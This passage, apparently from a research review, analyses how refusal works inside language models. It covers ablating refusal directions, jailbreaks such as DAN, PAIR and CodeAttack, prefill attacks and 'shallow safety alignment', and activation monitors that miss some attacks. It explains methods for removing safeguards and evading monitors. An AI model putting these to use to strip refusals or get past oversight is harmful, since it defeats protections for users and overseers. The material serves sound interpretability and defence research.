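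One of their findings is hard to interpret. They report that removing a safety direction almost eliminated refusals on safety grounds, while the rates of several other kinds of refusal stayed between about 0.3 and 0.5. This would suggest that the other kinds depend on something else. Yet their main safety direction reversed only 1.8 per cent of Gemma's refusals in the pooled test, far less than expected if it had eliminated all refusals on safety grounds.

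### Matching the topic

The harmful and harmless requests used to find the original direction differed in topic as well as harm, with questions about computer viruses and burglary in one set and speeches and college in the other. Subtracting the averages preserves every consistent difference between the two sets, including topic. Young (2026) reports in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* that Petrov matched the harmless requests to the harmful ones by topic and found no working refusal direction. We would expect this result under the mixture account if the difference in topic had contributed to the original direction's effect.

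The failure could also come from how the direction was computed. Averages of similar requests lie closer together, so random variation makes up more of the difference between them. Models also sometimes refuse harmless questions on dangerous subjects, and subtracting those would cancel part of the refusal signal. Researchers could check whether the matched direction separates new harmful requests from new harmless ones. If it does so reliably but still does not control refusal, noise is an unlikely explanation. Young calls the evidence for such refinements thin.

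Side effects provide some separate support for the mixture account. Removing the mean-difference direction lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test that includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, in all 13 of Arditi and colleagues' models. Removing the directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found by gradient descent lowered these scores about 40 per cent less on average, and those directions controlled refusal about as well. So stopping refusals doesn't require removing everything in the mean-difference direction.

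### Choosing the zero point

Ablation sets the component along a direction to zero, as if zero meant "no refusal". Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, argue that this assumption is unjustified because typical activations often lie far from zero. Suppose the average component along the refusal direction is 12 for harmful requests and 8 for harmless ones. Ablation sets both to 0, which is 8 below the harmless average, whereas the harmful average was only 4 above it. The model may then be in a state that no ordinary request produces.

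Their alternative sets the component relative to the harmless average:

new *x* = *x* − (*r̂* · *x*)*r̂* + (*r̂* · *m*)*r̂* + α*r*

Here *m* is the average activation on harmless requests. Setting α to 0 gives every request the usual harmless level (8 in the example), and setting it to 1 gives every request the usual harmful level (12).

The correction mattered most in an RWKV model, which is a recurrent network rather than a transformer. Ordinary ablation moved the model's activations too far and made it produce nonsense, which someone could have mistaken for a sign that it had no refusal direction. With the corrected edit, the model gave a coherent answer to a harmful request.

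Across ten models, the corrected method generally controlled refusal more consistently than adding a vector alone, but still imperfectly. On Llama 3 8B, it worked best with α slightly below 0 or above 1, and the model still behaved somewhat differently on harmful and harmless requests at the same setting. Marshall and colleagues suggest that their direction may be inaccurate or that removing it may not fully erase refusal. The affine account therefore improves on the single-direction account but does not show that one direction is enough.

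### Models that reason before they answer

The original experiment used models that begin their reply immediately, so they have to choose whether to refuse by the first word. Reasoning models write a chain of thought first and can make the decision there. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) tested four reasoning models on 1,946 requests, generating five chains of thought for each request and five answers from each chain. In all four models, answers from the same chain varied substantially less than answers from different chains. If the models had decided before reasoning, the variation should have been the same.

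The outcome was settled earlier in some models than in others. In a version of Llama 8B trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of the reasoning often settled the outcome on requests where different chains led to different answers. On one such request, the average compliance score was 0.98 out of 1 when the opening treated the question as the model's own problem, and 0 when it described someone else asking the question. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was settled more gradually.

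Yamaguchi and colleagues then computed refusal directions separately from the end of the prompt and from the chain of thought. Removing them increased harmful compliance in all four models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also typically reduced scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5 to 30 per cent of their original value. Because the edit may also damage the reasoning that leads to a refusal, increased compliance is weaker evidence here that the direction carries refusal in particular.

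### Refusals when tools are available

Models also refuse less when they can act through software tools. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same harmful requests in ordinary conversation and with instructions to carry them out through tools. Refusal rates were 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points lower with tools. The largest fall was in Llama 3.1 8B, which refused 94.1 per cent of requests in conversation and 9.6 per cent with tools. In every model, part of the fall appeared as soon as tools were visible, even when the instructions said to reply in prose. Some of the difference may come from scoring, because the researchers used a language model to judge conversations but looked for particular tool calls when models were told to use tools.

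They took the activations just before the reply and subtracted the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. They call the result a harm direction, although Arditi and colleagues used almost the same calculation to find their refusal direction. The conversational and tool directions had a cosine similarity between 0.22 and 0.71, depending on the model. Directions computed from two halves of the data within one setting had similarities of at least 0.94, so noise explains little of the difference between settings. Each direction could still usually separate harmful from harmless requests in the other setting, so the two have something in common.

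With tools present, a request also needed a higher reading along the harm direction before the model had a 50% chance of refusing. If refusal depended only on the position along one fixed line, the threshold would be the same with and without tools. Tools could have changed the zero point, as an affine function would allow, or later parts of the network could have used the signal differently. In either case, a direction derived from conversations may not reliably predict how the same model refuses when it has tools.

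### Older and newer open models

A single direction may not control refusal in newer chat models, even if it did in those of 2024. In November 2026, Young compared an older and a newer release from each of four model families, as well as a pair of smaller Qwen models. An automatic judge measured how many of 972 harmful requests the models still refused after several edits that removed directions, and after a broader edit that did not assume refusal lay along any direction. The table shows the change from the older release to the newer one in percentage points, so a positive number means the newer model refused more requests after the edit.

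| Pair | Edits that removed directions, on average | Broader edit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Smaller Qwen pair | +17.3 | +14.2 |

Resistance did not increase uniformly. Young ran each edit only once on the larger models, and repeated runs on the smaller pair suggested a standard deviation of about 9 points for a single result. Of the changes in the table, only OLMo's increase after direction removal stood out from this variation under both of Young's ways of modelling it. Gemma's increase after direction removal came entirely from requests for malicious code. On the other requests, the newer Gemma model kept fewer refusals than the older one.

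Removing Gemma 4 31B's mean-difference direction left it refusing 90.1 per cent of the requests, about the same as before the edit, while the broader edit reduced refusals to 0.6 per cent. This difference isn't clear evidence against a single direction. The broader edit had far more freedom to change the network, so its success doesn't show how many directions refusal occupies.

The removal may also have been incomplete. In Gemma 4, a rescaling step comes after the parts of each layer that Young edited and can put some of the removed direction back into the residual stream. Correcting for this in a different direction-based edit reduced the remaining refusals from 40.4 to 20.5 per cent, but also considerably reduced the model's general ability. In the newer OLMo model, the same correction lowered refusals only from 65.0 to 57.5 per cent, so this kind of incomplete removal explains little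 of that model's resistance.

OLMo's newer training may have spread refusal over more directions, or later layers may compensate better for what the edit removes. Young did not measure either. Training can change how well the original intervention works. In earlier research that Young cites, researchers ablated Llama 3 8B's refusal direction while training the model to keep refusing. This training reduced the attack's success rate from 53 to 10 per cent.

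## When a jailbreak works, has the model failed to recognise the harm?

Removing a refusal direction shows what happens when one particular signal disappears, but a jailbreak changes only the prompt. That change might weaken the refusal signal itself or something the network needs to produce it. Two of the table's explanations for the stop-sign reply differ on this point. In "missed harm", the model did not recognise the request as harmful, so nothing led it to refuse. In "blocked refusal", the model recognised the harm but did not refuse as it usually would.

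| | Harm signal at the end of the request | Refusal signal just before the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Missed harm | Weak | Weak |
| Blocked refusal | Strong | Weak |
| An ordinary refusal, for comparison | Strong | Strong |

Both explanations predict a weak refusal signal just before the reply, so measuring that signal can't distinguish them. Measuring the harm signal at the end of the request can, provided that the instrument really measures harm.

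### A weaker harm signal in Vicuna

Ball and colleagues built a harmfulness vector from pairs of questions, each made up of a harmful question and a harmless version that ChatGPT wrote using mostly the same words. This removed much of the difference in topic that makes other directions harder to interpret. They then measured how closely Vicuna's activations aligned with the vector at the end of the instruction. For harmful questions without a jailbreak, the average activation had a cosine similarity of 0.55 to the vector. The similarity was significantly lower for successful jailbreaks, as we would expect if the model had failed to recognise the harm.

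However, the vector may measure refusal as well as harm, because a chat model usually refuses the harmful question in each pair and answers the harmless one. Ball and colleagues also took their readings at the tag that closes the instruction, near the place where refusal forms. They note that Arditi and colleagues caused refusals by adding a vector of this kind and prevented them by removing it. If the vector mostly measures refusal, a low reading is just as likely when the jailbreak has blocked refusal as when the model has failed to recognise the harm.

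Across jailbreak types, a larger drop in the harm signal also did not correspond to a higher success rate. If jailbreaks worked only because the model failed to recognise harm, the attacks that lowered the signal most should generally have worked best. Ball and colleagues concluded that different mechanisms were probably involved. They also cite earlier research by Andy Zou and colleagues, who found that Vicuna could distinguish harmful from harmless prompts and still comply with jailbreaks, although that research covered only two types of jailbreak.

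### Separating harm from refusal

Models sometimes accept a harmful request or refuse a harmless one, and these mistakes make it possible to tell the two signals apart. Zhao and colleagues first recorded where activations clustered for requests that models handled correctly, with one cluster for refused harmful requests and another for accepted harmless ones. They then checked which cluster the activations for the mistakes were closer to.

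At the last token of the request, the activations for harmful requests that the model accepted were closer to those for harmful requests it refused. At the last template token before the reply, they were closer to those for harmless requests it accepted. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the opposite pattern at both positions. The activations therefore seem to reflect whether the request is harmful at the first position, and whether the model will accept or refuse it at the second.

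Clustering doesn't show what the network does with the information, so Zhao and colleagues also steered the models. Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a harmless request made the models refuse it. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, so they overlap little, but they could still affect the same later computation. The harmfulness direction might have made the request seem harmful to the model, or it might just have been another way to trigger a refusal.

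To decide between these, the researchers needed a task in which recognising harm and refusing would lead to different answers. In their "reply inversion task", they described what the user wanted, asked whether the prompt could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. This reverses the usual connection between harm and refusal, because a model that recognises harm has to answer with a word of agreement. The table gives the examples from Zhao and colleagues' conference slides.

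| What the user wants | Answer without steering | After changing the harmfulness direction | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| To make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
| To make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction reversed) | "No" |

If the harmfulness direction were only another trigger for refusal, adding it to the cake request should have left the answer at "No". If it only made words of agreement more likely, it should not have caused refusals in the earlier experiment. Both results are expected if adding the direction makes the model represent a request as more harmful.

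The bomb example is better evidence about the refusal direction than the cake example. Adding the direction in the bomb example changes the model's answer from "Certainly" to "No", whereas a direction that made requests seem more harmful would have left it at "Certainly". In the cake example, the model would have answered "No" anyway, so the steering may have had no effect.

### What counts as a refusal?

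When Zhao and colleagues posted a summary of the work online, a reader objected that "refusal" meant different things in different experiments. In the steering experiment, it meant a reply containing a standard phrase such as "Sorry", and in the inversion task it meant the answer "No". But a model that says a cake recipe could not cause harm has answered the question rather than refused to answer it. The reader suggested that this might even undermine the claim that the refusal direction controls refusal.

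The researchers replied that the term "refusal direction" mainly describes what the direction does. It leads the model to produce words that express refusal in the context, which may be shallower than what the reader called a true refusal. They thought it was an open question whether models represent the general idea of declining to answer or only learn to produce certain words. The reader then asked what would happen without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No". The researchers expected the model to sometimes ignore the question and decline, and sometimes answer with something like "No".

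The objection barely weakens the main finding, which depends on the harmfulness direction changing "No" to "Certainly". But it does affect how to interpret blocked refusal. If the refusal direction mostly promotes negative words, a jailbreak that weakens it may have changed how the model is about to begin its reply without overturning any decision to decline. The researchers expected mixed results from the free-form version of the task, which would make it a good test because the model can choose between declining and answering.

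The inversion task used plain requests, so it supports the interpretation of the directions but doesn't show which explanation fits jailbreaks. To test this, Zhao and colleagues scored jailbreak prompts by how close their activations were to each cluster. Refusal scores were negative overall, but harm scores stayed high for some types of jailbreak. They found the same separation after attacks on the weights, in which further training made models accept harmful instructions but had little effect on the harm signal.

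Zhao and colleagues also built a detector that uses the model's activations at the end of the request to detect harm. They report that on Alibaba's Qwen2 it identified 75 per cent of jailbreaks that used persuasion, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect harmful text. Most of these jailbreaks therefore plausibly worked by blocking the model's refusal even though it had recognised the harm. In the other 25 per cent, the model may have missed the harm, or the detector may have made mistakes.

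### Different attacks leave different signals

The findings from Vicuna and from Zhao and colleagues' models conflict less if different attacks work for different reasons. *HARC* reports both signals for three attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. DAN (short for "do anything now") tells the model to adopt an unrestricted persona. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite a request until it works, and CodeAttack hides the request in a programming task. The table shows the signals under successful attacks.

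| Attack | Harm at the end of the request | Refusal just before the reply | Harm while the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Strong | Suppressed | Strong |
| PAIR | Lower than for harmless requests | Active | Strong |
| CodeAttack | About as weak as for harmless requests | Suppressed | Moderate |

DAN fits the explanation that the attack blocks refusal, and CodeAttack fits the explanation that the model misses the harm. PAIR fits neither, because both explanations predict a weak refusal signal, yet the model produced a refusal signal and complied anyway. The low harm signal suggests that PAIR's rewriting hid the danger, but in that case there should have been little refusal signal.

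In *JailbreakScope*, He, Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 2 7B. They located the attention heads that contribute most to words of refusal and to words of agreement. They scaled their measurements so that 1 was the refusal head's normal level on harmful requests and the agreement head's normal level on harmless ones. With PAIR prompts, the refusal head stayed at 0.9997, but the agreement head rose from −0.02 to 0.98. The model may therefore have produced a refusal signal that a stronger push towards agreement outweighed.

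A simpler possibility is that the refusal signal is strong because the reply begins with a refusal. He and colleagues observed that some jailbroken replies do this and then provide the harmful content anyway. Researchers could test this explanation by sorting PAIR's successes by how the reply begins. If the refusal signal is also strong before replies that comply from the first word, competition between refusal and agreement becomes the better explanation.

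The pattern in *HARC* also depends on the model and the layer. On Qwen2.5 7B, *HARC* reports moderate to high levels of both signals for DAN and PAIR, so neither attack clearly suppressed either signal. CodeAttack still looked like a harmless request. On Llama, the harmfulness and refusal directions were closely aligned around layer 12 of 32 and separated most clearly in the late layers, where the table's readings were taken. A measurement from the middle layers may therefore mix the two signals. Ball and colleagues took theirs halfway through Vicuna, which is another reason to doubt that they measured harm alone. However, the alignment did not peak in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, and it may not in Vicuna either.

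For all three attacks, the harm signal was present once the model was writing its reply. The researchers measured this by averaging activations over the reply's first 32 tokens and comparing them with a direction computed from harmful and harmless replies. A harm signal that is missing at the end of the request can therefore appear a few words later. With PAIR, the model seems to have missed the harm in the question and recognised it in its own answer, yet it continued. The refusal signal also returned during replies to DAN and PAIR, but the researchers think it came too late to change them. Prefills, which supply the opening words of the reply, are a simpler example of a harm signal without refusal. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* reports that the harm reading stays between 0.91 and 0.98 on prompts where a prefill has removed the refusal.

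A monitor that checks the activations for signs of harm at the end of the request should catch DAN on Llama 3.1 8B but would probably miss PAIR and CodeAttack. Checking them during the reply should also catch PAIR, but only after the model has written the first few words.

*HARC* then trains models so that harm and refusal signals rise together. If its account is right, this should work better against attacks that leave at least one signal active than against CodeAttack, which leaves neither active. On Llama 3.1 8B, the training cut PAIR's success rate from 47 to 6 per cent, but CodeAttack's only from 35 to 29 per cent.

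This support is weaker than it seems. Ordinary refusal training on the same data reduced PAIR's success to 4.7 per cent and raised CodeAttack's to 45.5 per cent. Safety training therefore affects the two attacks differently whether or not the training links the two signals. The success tests also left out DAN, where the prediction is clearest because its harm signal is strong and only the refusal is missing.

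### Do jailbreaks share a mechanism?

One correction can stop many types of jailbreak, which is surprising if they leave such different signals. For each type, Ball and colleagues calculated a jailbreak vector, the average difference between activations on a request with the jailbreak and on the same request without it. They then subtracted one type's vector while Vicuna responded to attacks of another type that had previously succeeded. They tested 12 types, with 20 successful examples of each, and on average only about 3 per cent of the attacks still worked. Vicuna continued to answer harmless questions, so subtracting the vectors did not simply make it refuse everything.

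In the control tests, subtracting a random vector of the same size left 79 per cent of the attacks working, and subtracting the vector for translation into Italian left 38 per cent. Ball and colleagues treat the Italian vector as noise because translation alone jailbroke Vicuna on only 3.7 per cent of requests, but noise should have had about as little effect as the random vector. The Italian vector may share something with the jailbreak vectors, such as a general change that occurs whenever a request departs from plain English. The best evidence for a mechanism specific to successful jailbreaks is therefore the difference between 38 and 3 per cent, which is still large.

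Ball and colleagues (2026) suggest that diverse jailbreaks may exploit a common mechanism. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used 35 attack methods on 300 harmful requests, collected 10,800 attempts, and trained probes to predict from the last token of the prompt whether an attempt would succeed. On new attempts with familiar methods, the probes were right more than 80 per cent of the time for three models and at least 70 per cent for the other two. When they left each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn, average accuracy on the omitted methods ranged from 41 to 79 per cent, depending on the model and type of probe. Guessing would score about 50 per cent.

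Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreak methods exploit distinct features of prompts. But a probe can fail on a new method even if all the methods work in the same way. Suppose half of the training methods succeed 80 per cent of the time and the other half 20 per cent. A probe could then predict whether an attack succeeds with 80 per cent accuracy just by identifying which method produced the prompt. It would have no basis for predicting the success of a new method, and its failure there would not show why any of the attacks worked. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that there may be universal features that their probes did not capture.

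The two findings are also compatible if attacks have different causes but a common effect. Suppose that jailbreak type *j* shifts the activations by *c* + *uⱼ*, where *c* is a shared change that weakens refusal and *uⱼ* is specific to that type. Subtracting the vector for type *k* leaves

(*c* + *uⱼ*) − (*c* + *uₖ*) = *uⱼ* − *uₖ*

The shared part cancels, so the model can refuse again, and the specific parts may not matter much for refusal. But a probe has to separate successes from failures, and the specific parts may be the easiest way to do that in the training data. The probe can then rely on features that a new method lacks, even though that method also produces *c*. The jailbreak vectors mostly had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, as this decomposition predicts if the shared and specific parts are about equally long.

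A shared change of this kind would not show that the attacks have the same cause. The jailbreak vector comes from comparing prompts the model often answers with prompts it usually refuses, so every effective jailbreak's vector probably includes some weakening of refusal. DAN could cause that weakening by blocking refusal, and CodeAttack could cause it by hiding the harm. Subtracting the vector could then stop both attacks without showing what either did earlier in the network.

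Another result from Kirch and colleagues points to a common effect. They used their probes to push activations towards predicted jailbreak success or failure while models responded to 100 plain harmful requests. On average across the five models, pushing towards success with the best type of probe raised compliance from 21 to 41 per cent, and pushing towards failure lowered it to 4.8 per cent. Features learnt from jailbreaks therefore also influence replies to requests without one. The choice of model may explain some of the remaining disagreement. The probes transferred best to new jailbreak methods on Ministral 8B, which had no explicit safety training and was easy to jailbreak. Vicuna, the only model Ball and colleagues used, is also known to be vulnerable.

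*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares successful and failed attacks on a Gemma and a Llama model. Features associated with refusal became much less active when adversarial suffixes succeeded and changed little when the suffixes failed. Features associated with harm behaved differently in the two models. These results are consistent with many successful attacks sharing a weaker refusal signal but not a weaker harm signal.

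He and colleagues argue for a more specific common mechanism, in which jailbreaks cause the model to represent harmful requests as safe. They trained probes on harmful and harmless prompts and applied them to seven attacks on five models. In early layers, the probes classified most jailbreaks as safe. In the last layers of Llama 2 7B, they still classified some as safe, but classified PAIR and another attack, AutoDAN, as harmful.

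But these probes read the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations reflect the coming response. When He and colleagues translated the probes' directions into vocabulary, two of the three types of probe gave words such as "Sure" at one end and "cannot" or "Sorry" at the other. The probes may therefore have measured refusal. If so, a "safe" reading is as likely when the jailbreak blocks refusal as when the model fails to recognise the harm. He and colleagues also found correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 between these readings and the activity of the refusal and agreement heads. But they chose those heads by their contribution to words taken from the probes' directions, so some correlation was likely under either explanation.

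### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

Averages over a type of attack can hide differences between requests. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a strategy that works on requests about violence may fail on requests about cyberattacks. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions in the activations varied more between categories of risk than refusal directions did. This may explain the difference, since a prompt could hide one kind of harm and leave another easy to detect.

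The 2026 paper introduces LOCA, a method that starts from a harmful request and a successful jailbreak version of it. The method looks for the smallest set of interpretable changes to the activations that makes the model refuse the jailbreak version. For example, if restoring a feature that represents violence is enough to make the model refuse, that supports the missed-harm explanation for that prompt. If restoring the harm features has no effect but restoring a refusal feature makes the model refuse, that supports the blocked-refusal explanation. The researchers tested the method on Gemma, Llama and Qwen chat models.

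Finding feature changes that restore refusal gives a causal explanation of a jailbreak, but those features need not be the ones the jailbreak suppressed. Adding the refusal direction makes a model refuse even harmless requests, so a change that acts directly on refusal could appear to explain almost any jailbreak. A change to a harm feature is more informative, especially if the feature was active on the original request, weak in the jailbreak, and only needs to return to its original level to restore refusal. Several equally small sets of changes may also work, in which case finding one does not rule out the others.

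### Requests in code and in other languages

Mismatched generalisation is the idea that models can read kinds of input that their safety training did not cover, such as encoded or translated requests. The model might fail to recognise the harm in such a request, or it might recognise the harm but be blocked from refusing. Ball and colleagues' results can't show which happens with Base64, the main example in the 2023 study, because their analysis left it out, along with a letter-substitution code.

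CodeAttack provides some evidence for missed harm. On Llama 3.1 8B, the harm signal at the end of the request stayed near zero in every layer. *HARC* also reports that the signal rose to a moderate level during the reply. The model may not have pieced together the disguised request until it began the programming task. On this view, the harm became apparent only after the point at which the model normally decides whether to refuse, so the attack's success was not simply a failure of safety training to cover code.

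However, the harmfulness direction came from requests in plain English and might not measure harm well in code. An experimenter could recompute it from harmful and harmless requests that both use the code format. If the new direction separated the two kinds at the end of the request, the network would have represented the harm in a form that the original direction missed. *HARC* proposes including such attacks when computing the directions, though its aim is to improve the defence.

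CodeChameleon encrypts a request and gives the model code to decrypt it. Its effects show that encoded attacks can work in different ways, and that one attack may work differently on two models. He and colleagues found that on Llama 2 7B, it reduced the refusal head to 0.48 of its usual activity, while the agreement head was as active as it normally is for harmless requests. On Vicuna 7B, the refusal head stayed at its usual level, and the agreement head reached only half its normal level for harmless requests.

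*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) distinguishes the ability to refuse from the signal that triggers refusal. The refusal direction was much the same across languages, so models don't need to learn a new way of refusing in each one. But in many languages, harmful and harmless requests were poorly separated at the layer from which the researchers took the direction. They consider this a major reason translated requests can get past safety training.

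They also computed a vector from the difference between harmful requests that succeeded and those that the model refused. Adding it to refused requests made 20 to 70 per cent of them succeed, while subtracting it from successful ones made the model refuse nearly all of them. This supports the view that the model could still refuse the successful requests, but the prompts had failed to activate refusal.

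Poor separation at that layer doesn't show that the model missed the harm. The paper describes refusal as "downstream" of identifying harm, so the harm signal might be strong at the end of the request but fail to reach the place where refusal forms. Measuring a harmfulness direction at the end of the request in each language would help to show whether the model recognised the harm. Such a study should count an attack as successful only if the reply contains the harmful content, not if it merely translates the request back into English.

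## Do forced openings show that safety training reaches only the first words?

If a model's refusal is determined just before it replies, an attacker can bypass it by writing the first words of the reply. Models that refuse a harmful request will often answer it when the reply already starts with compliant words, known as a prefill. Qi, Panda and colleagues inferred from this and other attacks that safety training mainly changes a model's first few output tokens, which they call "shallow safety alignment" (*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, 2024).

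Their idea is easiest to see if we split the probability of a harmful reply into two factors:

P(harmful reply) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

Suppose the two factors are 0.5 and 0.9 in a base model. Safety training could lower the first to 0.001 and leave the second alone. The probability of a harmful reply would then be 0.0009, and the model would look safe in ordinary tests. A prefill sets the first factor to 1, which raises the probability to 0.9. Deeper training would have lowered the second factor too.

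### Where training changes the output

To see which tokens training had affected, Qi and colleagues took 330 harmful requests and had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo answer them. They fed these answers to the chat and base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, and compared the two versions' predictions at each position using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = sum over possible next tokens of P(chat) × log[P(chat) / P(base)]

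This measure is zero if the two versions make identical predictions. It was much higher at the first few tokens of the answer than at later ones.

Adding a prefill that began a refusal cut the base models' harmful replies from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent for Llama 2 and from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent for Gemma. Base models can therefore already continue a refusal once it has started, so training could make them seem safe just by making that opening likely. The result does not show that safety training actually works this way.

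Finally, they prefilled the chat version of Llama 2 7B with the start of a harmful answer. They repeated the test after training the model further on 256 harmful requests paired with refusals. In half of these examples, up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer came before the refusal. The table shows how often the model continued with harmful content.

| Tokens of the harmful answer supplied | Original chat model | After the further training |
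|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The right-hand column shows that a language model can learn to break off a harmful answer despite its tendency to continue a text. But the further training used examples of exactly this situation, so attacks it did not cover are a better test of whether depth matters in general. On the same requests, varying the sampling settings succeeded 54.9 per cent of the time before the training and 11.3 per cent after it. The success rate of suffixes optimised to produce a compliant opening fell from 36.5 to 18.4 per cent. Showing that the depth of the training caused these drops, rather than its amount, would require a comparison with training on the same number of ordinary refusal examples.

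Shallow alignment also helps explain why a little harmful training undoes refusal so quickly. When Qi and colleagues trained the chat model on 100 harmful answers, six updates to the weights raised the share of harmful replies from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent, and the model's predictions changed most at the first tokens. They then repeated the attack with a strong penalty on changes to the first five tokens and a weak one on later changes. At the end of training, 4.6 per cent of replies were harmful, compared with 88.9 per cent without the penalty. This is good evidence that the attack works largely through the opening, because they intervened on the supposed cause, but we can't tell from it how the protected model would continue a harmful opening written by someone else.

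### Two explanations of a successful prefill

Language models learn to continue whatever text they are given, so a prefill could succeed for either of two reasons. Safety training may have left nothing in the network that could stop a harmful answer once it has begun. Or it may have left a refusal signal that stays active during the answer but is weaker than the model's tendency to continue the text.

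The divergence measurements can't separate these, because they compare only the models' outputs. If the pull to continue outweighs a refusal signal, the chat model's predictions will look like the base model's even with the signal present. Some of the pattern may also be unrelated to safety. Twenty tokens into any answer, the grammar and subject already determine much of what comes next, so almost any further training might change the opening most. Measuring the divergence on harmless answers would show how much of the early peak is specific to refusal.

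The prefill results are similarly ambiguous. Even when the response began with 40 tokens of a harmful answer, 43 per cent of Llama 2's continuations were not harmful. This could mean that safety training still had some effect, or only that a small model often writes poor continuations. The fair comparison is with the base model given the same 40 tokens.

Changing the safety training can also move the early peak. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request and write a decision token before it responds. The divergence from the untrained model then spreads over the assessment, is highest near the decision token, and fades afterwards. Reasoning models can settle on a refusal during their chain of thought, which also suggests that the important tokens are wherever training has placed the decision.

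### Eliminating explanations of a prefill

In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Alex Kwon studied the internals of small open models to find out why prefills work. The study is useful partly because several of its most impressive results failed their controls. Prefilling a short agreeable opening cut refusals by Alibaba's Qwen2.5 1.5B from 100 to 3 per cent on 100 harmful requests.

The high harm readings under a prefill count against the explanation that the model missed the harm in the request. The prefill comes after the request and can't change the activations there, so the readings were bound to stay the same. Kwon's finding is that they were strong to begin with, since harmless requests averaged only 0.055, against more than 0.9 for the harmful ones.

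If the harm reading is strong but has no effect on the reply, the network might not be using it. Nearly every request succeeded under the stronger prefill, so there were too few refusals to check this. Kwon therefore used a weaker, non-committal prefill, under which the model refused 41 requests and complied with 29. The model was somewhat more likely to refuse requests with a stronger harm reading. A refused request had a higher reading than an accepted one between 63 and 72 per cent of the time, depending on the layer, where chance would be 50. This fits the idea that the stronger prefill outweighs the harm reading, but with only 70 requests the evidence is modest.

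Next, Kwon tried to bring refusal back by changing activations while the prefill stayed in place. The table gives results for one middle layer.

| Change to the activations | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| Replace the whole state with an average from harmful requests | 100% |
| Replace the whole state with an average from harmless requests | 100% |
| Add the harm direction | 48% |
| Add a random direction of the same size (average of 24) | 14% |
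| Add the difference between the model's refusing and complying states | 74% |
| Add a random vector of that size | 0% |

Replacing the whole state probably restores refusal just by breaking the continuation, after which the model responds to the request as it normally would. In the second row, a state with no harm signal restored refusal as well as the state in the first row, which carried the signal. This refutes the explanation the first row would suggest on its own, that the prefill works by erasing the harm signal and that restoring the signal restores refusal.

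Adding only the harm direction passed the same kind of test, but less convincingly. The 24 random directions restored 14 per cent of refusals on average, though some restored none and one restored 60 per cent. When Kwon computed the harm direction from separate requests, it restored 42 per cent, against 13 per cent for random directions. The harm direction therefore influences refusal during the reply, but part of its effect would come from any push of that size.

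The vector in the fifth row covers everything that differs between refusing and complying, not only harm. Kwon computed it from 260 requests and tested it on 100 others. It raised refusals of harmless requests only from 12 to 18 per cent, so it did not simply make the model refuse everything.

These interventions also show that the critical region, the "first words", is short but longer than a single token. Adding the harm direction over the first half of a 22-token stretch, which included the prefill, restored refusal on 42 per cent of requests, and adding it over the whole stretch did no better. Adding it over the second half restored refusal on only 6 per cent, even at double strength, and adding it at the first position alone restored refusal on 9 per cent.

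### The base-model control

None of this shows whether the prefill actively suppresses a refusal mechanism or the model continues the prefill for the same reason it continues any text. Kwon tested this by stopping the early tokens of the reply from attending to the prefill. As a control, he blocked an equal amount of attention to other parts of the prompt.

If the prefill works by suppressing refusal, this should have little effect on a base model, but if the model is only continuing text, the base model should also stop producing the harmful continuation. The table shows how often an automatic rule found harmful content.

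| Model | Nothing blocked | Attention to the prefill blocked | Equal attention blocked elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, chat version | 51% | 18% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, base version | 64% | 25% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base version | 68% | 30% | 66% |

The fall was at least as large in the base models as in the chat model. This is strong evidence that the effect comes from ordinary continuation rather than suppression of a safety mechanism, at least for the part that depends on attention. The chat model's results alone could easily have supported the opposite conclusion, because blocking attention to the prefill also raised its refusal rate from 3 to 24 per cent.

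Those returning refusals show that safety training had some effect on later tokens, though a weak one compared with the effect of the existing text. When blocking attention lowered the probability of the compliant continuation, the chat model moved about eight times as much of the lost probability to refusal words as the base model did. Kwon could not determine whether the prefill had been suppressing this tendency to refuse or whether the model merely falls back on refusal when the continuation fails.

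The test could not affect the first word after the prefill, because the network predicts that word from the prefill's last token. Even with attention blocked throughout the reply, the chat model refused only 29 per cent of requests, so the prefill must also influence the reply in other ways.

Most of the experiments used models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. The chat version of Qwen2.5 7B still refused 24 per cent of requests after the same prefill, and blocking attention no longer clearly restored refusals, although it still reduced harmful content. These results don't show whether much larger models have a stronger refusal mechanism later in the reply.

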